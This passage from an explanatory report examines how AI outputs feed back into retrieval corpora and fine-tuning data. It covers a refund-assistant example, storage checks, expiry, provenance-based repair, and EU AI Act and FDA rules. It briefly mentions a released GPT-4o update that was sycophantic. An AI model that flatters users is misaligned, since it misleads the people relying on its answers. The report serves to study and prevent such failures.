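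*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) examines the practice under four principles of medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting patients' choices, and fairness. These principles can conflict. Random selection spreads the burden fairly, but patients who learn of it may want to opt out, and if mostly high-risk patients opt out, the remaining group no longer represents everyone. Withholding the score is easiest to justify when its benefit is small or uncertain and ordinary care is good.

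In the pre-eclampsia proposal, the hospital doesn't calculate the score for these women. Calculating it and hiding it from their doctors would provide better monitoring data, because the hospital could compare each prediction with an outcome that the prediction had not influenced. But the hospital would then be withholding a warning about a particular woman from the person treating her.

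## Breaking the loop: safeguards and legal duties

Monitoring can reveal that the headphone company's assistant gives the wrong refund period, but the loop continues until somebody interrupts it. The best time is before the company reuses the answer, because one stored answer can lead to articles, summaries and training examples that are much harder to find.

### Before an answer is stored

The simplest rule is to store nothing the model wrote. This avoids the drop in citation accuracy that Chinthala measured when every answer went into the corpus. Two of the three agents that Xiong and colleagues tested also did better with a fixed memory than with one that stored every run.

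There is evidence that this rule throws away good material. The content-farm articles in Yu and colleagues' experiment were correct more often than the pages they displaced. The benefit of write-back also varies more than Chinthala's averages show. With a fixed corpus, the retriever found something close for 81% of programming questions but for none in the other three sets. On one of those, Natural Questions, coverage rose from 0% to 99% when the system stored every answer and to 37% when it stored only answers that passed automatic checks. A company gains most from write-back on topics its corpus doesn't cover, where it also has the least material to check answers against.

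Chinthala's system runs three checks before it stores an answer:

1. **Grounding:** for each sentence, a second model estimates how likely it is that one of the retrieved passages implies it. The average over all sentences must be at least 0.65.
2. **Attribution:** the answer's citations must point to passages that the retriever actually returned.
3. **Novelty:** the answer must differ enough from everything already in the corpus.

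The first check is weak because it averages the sentence scores. Suppose a refund answer has four sentences. Three score 0.95, and the false one, which gives a refund period of 30 days, scores 0.05. The average is 0.725, so the answer passes. Requiring every sentence to reach the threshold would stop it. The retrieved passages can also include earlier stored answers, so once the false help article is in the corpus, a later answer of "30 days" is fully grounded. The novelty check doesn't stop the first false article either, because nothing else in the corpus gives that refund period.

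The checks rejected about 72% of the answers and raised the time per question from 32 to 71 seconds. Chinthala argues that this strictness is justified because a polluted corpus is hard to clean up. The experiment used only 500 questions per set, so it doesn't show whether errors that pass the checks build up over time.

*CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing training data, compares each generated answer with the exact source text the model used. It stores that text when the answer is generated, because a second search might return a slightly different passage. A judge model scores the answer from 0 to 1, and by default the toolkit rejects anything below 0.7. *CuratorKIT* recommends using a separate model as the judge because models score their own output leniently. But even a perfect judge would approve the refund article, because its 30-day figure matches the ticket it was based on.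 The article has to be checked against a source outside the loop, in this case the refund policy.

People can do this check, though they may be too quick to accept a well-written draft. Glickman and Sharot's participants absorbed part of a network's bias after seeing its answers, but clinicians at St. Michael's Hospital disagreed with 34 of 100 alerts, so people don't accept everything a model produces. Neither study involved fluent text, so we can't use them to estimate how many false articles a reviewer would approve. In Adam and colleagues' simulation, correcting half of the false labels slowed the model's decline more than a stricter alarm threshold did, so even an imperfect reviewer can help. The headphone company could improve the chance of catching errors by having the reviewer look up the refund period in the policy before opening the draft. At ten minutes each, 100 drafts a month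 would take about 17 hours.

Expiry dates limit the damage from errors that get through. Suppose each false article leads to a new one every two months on average. If articles expire after one month, each leads to an average of half a new article, and the error dies out. With a three-month limit, the average rises to one and a half, and the error spreads. The refund error is harder to remove this way, because the company's tool drafts an article whenever it finds one missing. After the false article expires, the tool will write it again from the next ticket that contains "30 days". True articles expire as well, so a company with 600 articles and a six-month limit would have to recheck 100 a month. Neither Chinthala nor Chen and colleagues tested expiry dates, so the case for them rests on this kind of reasoning.

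### When the system searches

A company that wants to keep generated articles can give them less weight in the search. In the BM25 calculation earlier, the refund policy scored 2.9 and the help article 11.3. Halving the article's score would still leave it well ahead, and the company would have to cut it by about three quarters to put the policy first. Both texts would probably still reach the prompt, where the model may rely on the article, as it did in the simulations by Druck and Smith.

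A stricter safeguard is to keep official and generated documents in separate corpora and search the generated ones only if the system finds nothing suitable in the official ones. This works as long as the search finds the policy, but the refund error began because the retriever missed it, and the same miss would now send the system to the false article. For questions about the company's own rules, it would be safer for the assistant to pass the question to an employee when it finds no suitable official document than to search the generated ones.

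Removing near-duplicates stops ten copies of an answer from taking all ten places in the results. It doesn't filter out a single false article, and it can give that article more weight. Suppose nine help pages correctly give the refund period as 14 days in almost the same words, and one page says 30. After deduplication, the model sees one page for each figure. Druck and Smith point out that similar results sometimes reflect real agreement, and that a system can't easily tell when they do. When Chen and colleagues removed results with too much shared wording, answer accuracy held up, but human text still lost most of its places.

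Druck and Smith also noticed in early experiments that answers collapsed less often when the search returned smaller chunks, probably because a small chunk rarely contains a complete answer. Smaller chunks may therefore preserve some variety in a list of streamers, but they probably won't help with a short answer like "30 days", which fits in even the smallest chunk.

A company usually has no record of who wrote the text it takes from the public web, so it would need a detector. Filtering out everything that looks machine-written would remove about 43% of the references that ChatGPT gave for Druck and Smith's questions in June 2026. Most of those pages probably do little harm to variety, since AI-generated pages by unknown authors had almost no citation advantage. Detectors also remove human writing. An off-the-shelf detector lowered accuracy this way in Huang and colleagues' loop before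 any machine text had entered the corpus. A detector that misses one page in ten may not be good enough, because a single reference written by the model itself can trigger collapse.

Druck and Smith suggest comparing each page with the model's answer to find pages the model wrote. This is harder than ordinary detection and could also flag a page by someone who reached the same conclusion independently. They list filtering, removing near-duplicates and prompting for variety as possible remedies but test none of them in the paper.

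A system can trace citations back to a primary source without judging anyone's writing style. The help article cites a ticket whose answer drew on a passage about exchanges, so the chain never reaches the refund policy and the system can withhold the answer. This check could have caught even the first wrong answer. It depends on complete provenance records, though, and the guide that an employee wrote from memory has none for the 30-day figure. The model can also cite the right document and still give the wrong number, so a further check has to compare the number with the document.

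### Before a new model goes live

A steady supply of fresh human data limits how far bias can grow, but it removes an existing error slowly. Suppose half of the assistant's refund answers are wrong, each month's tickets replace the last month's as training data, and the model copies the proportions it sees. If employees answer 10% of the refund tickets from the official policy, the share of wrong answers falls to 14% after a year. This assumes someone has deleted the false article. If it is still online, the assistant keeps retrieving it, and the share falls more slowly or not at all.

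Updating less often gives people more time to find an error before it reaches the weights. With quarterly instead of monthly updates, a mistake in January's tickets wouldn't affect the model until the end of March. But each batch would contain the same proportion of wrong answers, so the loop would be slower but just as strong. Adam and colleagues found frequent updates harmful only when they discarded the old data, so keeping that data may matter more than the schedule. Slow updates also leave the model using outdated rules after products and policies change.

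Requiring approval before release can keep a bad model from reaching users, provided the company decides in advance which results will block it. OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update despite its expert testers' doubts. Companies should also compare each new model with both the original version and the previous one. The assistant that loses 0.8 points per release would then exceed a one-point limit at the second update, when it is 1.6 points below the original, if the test is large enough to measure such a difference.

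### Which safeguard would have stopped the refund error

The refund error spreads through both the corpus and the weights, and most safeguards act on only one of them.

| Safeguard | Effect on the false article | Effect on the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the answer with the refund policy before reusing the ticket | Prevents it | Prevents the error |
| Publish no self-authored articles | Prevents it | Error still enters through tickets |
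| Make articles expire | Removes it until the tool drafts another | Little |
| Give generated text a lower rank | Weakens its influence | Slows the error |
| Remove near-duplicates | None while there is only one | None |
| Have employees answer 10% of refund tickets | None | Slows the error |
| Update every three months | None | Delays the error |
| Ask about refunds before each release | Can reveal it if the test uses the current corpus | Blocks the faulty model |

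The comparison with the refund policy is the only check in the table that stops both routes on its own, because it happens before the ticket can become an article or a training example. If the company had made the comparison before the assistant replied, the first customer would not have received the wrong answer either. Checking only the drafts of new articles would still let the wrong answer reach the model through fine-tuning.

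This safeguard needs a written rule to compare with, which the company may not have for questions such as the one about hearing aids.

### Removing an error and everything derived from it

Suppose the assistant gave its first wrong answer on March 3 and the company discovers the problem on June 20. Correcting the help article won't be enough, because by then an employee may have copied the error into a guide, someone may have translated it, and the company has fine-tuned the model three times on tickets that repeat it.

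A thorough repair takes several steps:

1. Pause the article tool and the monthly fine-tuning, so that they don't make new copies during the repair.
2. Follow the provenance records forward from the wrong answer to every article, summary, training example and model version that depends on it.
3. Search all documents for the claim itself, including those written by people, because an employee's guide may have no recorded link to the answer.
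4. Restore the corpus and the model from March 1 together.
5. Put back the documents added since then that don't contain or depend on the error, and retrain on the remaining tickets.
6. Test the whole system with differently worded questions about refunds before restarting the tools.

The company has to restore both because either one can bring the error back into the other. It can't find and delete the 30 days in the model's weights, so it needs an earlier version of the model or a new training run without the bad tickets.

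Good records make this much easier. If the company has added 200 documents since March 1 and its records show that six of them depend on the error, it can put the other 194 back. Without records, somebody has to check all 200. Restoring old documents can also bring back outdated information. If the company changed its exchange period in May, the March corpus still contains the old one.

OpenAI's experience shows why it matters to find problems early. The company could go back to the model it had before the sycophantic update, but it traced the goblins too late to keep them out of GPT-5.5's training data. Neither case shows whether a model and a corpus can be restored together.

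### The EU's rule on feedback loops

The European Union's AI Act is one of the few laws that mention feedback loops by name. Article 15(4) requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to remove the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", or reduce it as far as they can (wording reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). They must also address any remaining loops with suitable measures. The article doesn't prescribe particular safeguards, such as a minimum share of human data.

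Article 10 also requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and test data for harmful biases, whether or not the systems keep learning. This is especially important where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, as when a hospital retrains a risk model on patients whose care the model has changed.

Other articles help indirectly. Article 14 requires providers to design their systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. That may be too short for a slow loop, because an error that goes unnoticed for a year could have started before the oldest surviving log.

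None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. According to the National Law Review, the first group includes AI for employment, education and credit assessment, and the second includes medical devices. A refund assistant probably falls into neither group.

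Many older systems may be exempt from these duties for longer. A high-risk system released before its deadline has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. The provision doesn't specify whether regular retraining counts as a significant change of design. If it doesn't, a bank could keep retraining an old credit model on the outcomes of its own decisions without having to comply with Article 15(4).

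### Approving future changes in advance

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI used as a medical device. A manufacturer normally has to make a new submission before a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, *§ 360e–4* of the U.S. Code has exempted changes that follow a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews in advance. The device must also be safe and effective without the changes.

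FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes an optional plan with three parts: the planned changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. In an FDA webinar of the same title, Paulsen, Jacobs and Adebowale (2025) gave the example of software that highlights possible cancers during imaging. The manufacturer may retrain it to work faster if accuracy stays above a limit set in the plan. Using it with a different dose of the imaging drug would require a new submission because the plan doesn't include that change.

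The plans include some of the safeguards that a retraining loop needs. The FDA's 2024 guidance, which Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024) reproduces, recommends testing each new version against both the original device and the latest one. A manufacturer that can't resolve a change's failure should record the result and not release the change. The 2025 guidance has replaced that text. The statute has a similar safeguard for competitors' products. A manufacturer that seeks clearance by showing that its new device is equivalent to an existing one must compare it with the existing device as it was before any changes under a plan, so a series of small declines can't lower the standard for the new device.

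An update can pass the tests in a manufacturer's plan and still reinforce a feedback loop if the test data are contaminated. One of the FDA's examples, as Healthcare Dive describes it, is an intensive-care alarm that the manufacturer retrains to reduce false alarms. In the earlier example of 1,000 intensive-care patients, 187 survived after an alarm, seven of them because of it. If the manufacturer counts all 187 alarms as false, the model learns to ignore patients like those seven and scores better on the test as a result. The plan should explain how the manufacturer will establish the correct answers, so that an FDA reviewer has a chance to notice the error.

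### A changing corpus around an unchanged model

Suppose a hospital's assistant answers doctors' questions by searching patient notes, and doctors also use it to write new notes. Even if the manufacturer never changes the model, an error in one note can reappear in later answers and then in later notes.

It is unclear whether this system "continues to learn" in the sense of Article 15(4), because its weights stay the same. The notes aren't training, validation or test data, so Article 10's duty to look for biased feedback doesn't clearly cover them. If the assistant is high-risk, its provider still has general duties to manage risks and keep accuracy consistent throughout the system's life, but would have to recognise the loop without a rule that clearly refers to it.

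An FDA change control plan covers changes that the manufacturer intends to make to the device, which don't include notes that doctors add. The FDA recognises part of the problem in draft guidance, which Guerrieri (2025) summarises in *FDA Perspective*. The guidance warns that changes in input data can affect an AI device's performance over time and be hard to identify, and it recommends a monitoring plan. For generative AI in mental health devices, Guerrieri lists the limits on automatic updates as an open question.

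Both sets of rules also place duties on whoever is responsible for a particular product. On the public web, one company's model may write a page containing an error, another company's chatbot may cite that page, and a third company may train a model on the chatbot's answer. Each company could meet every duty for its own product while the error circulated among all three.
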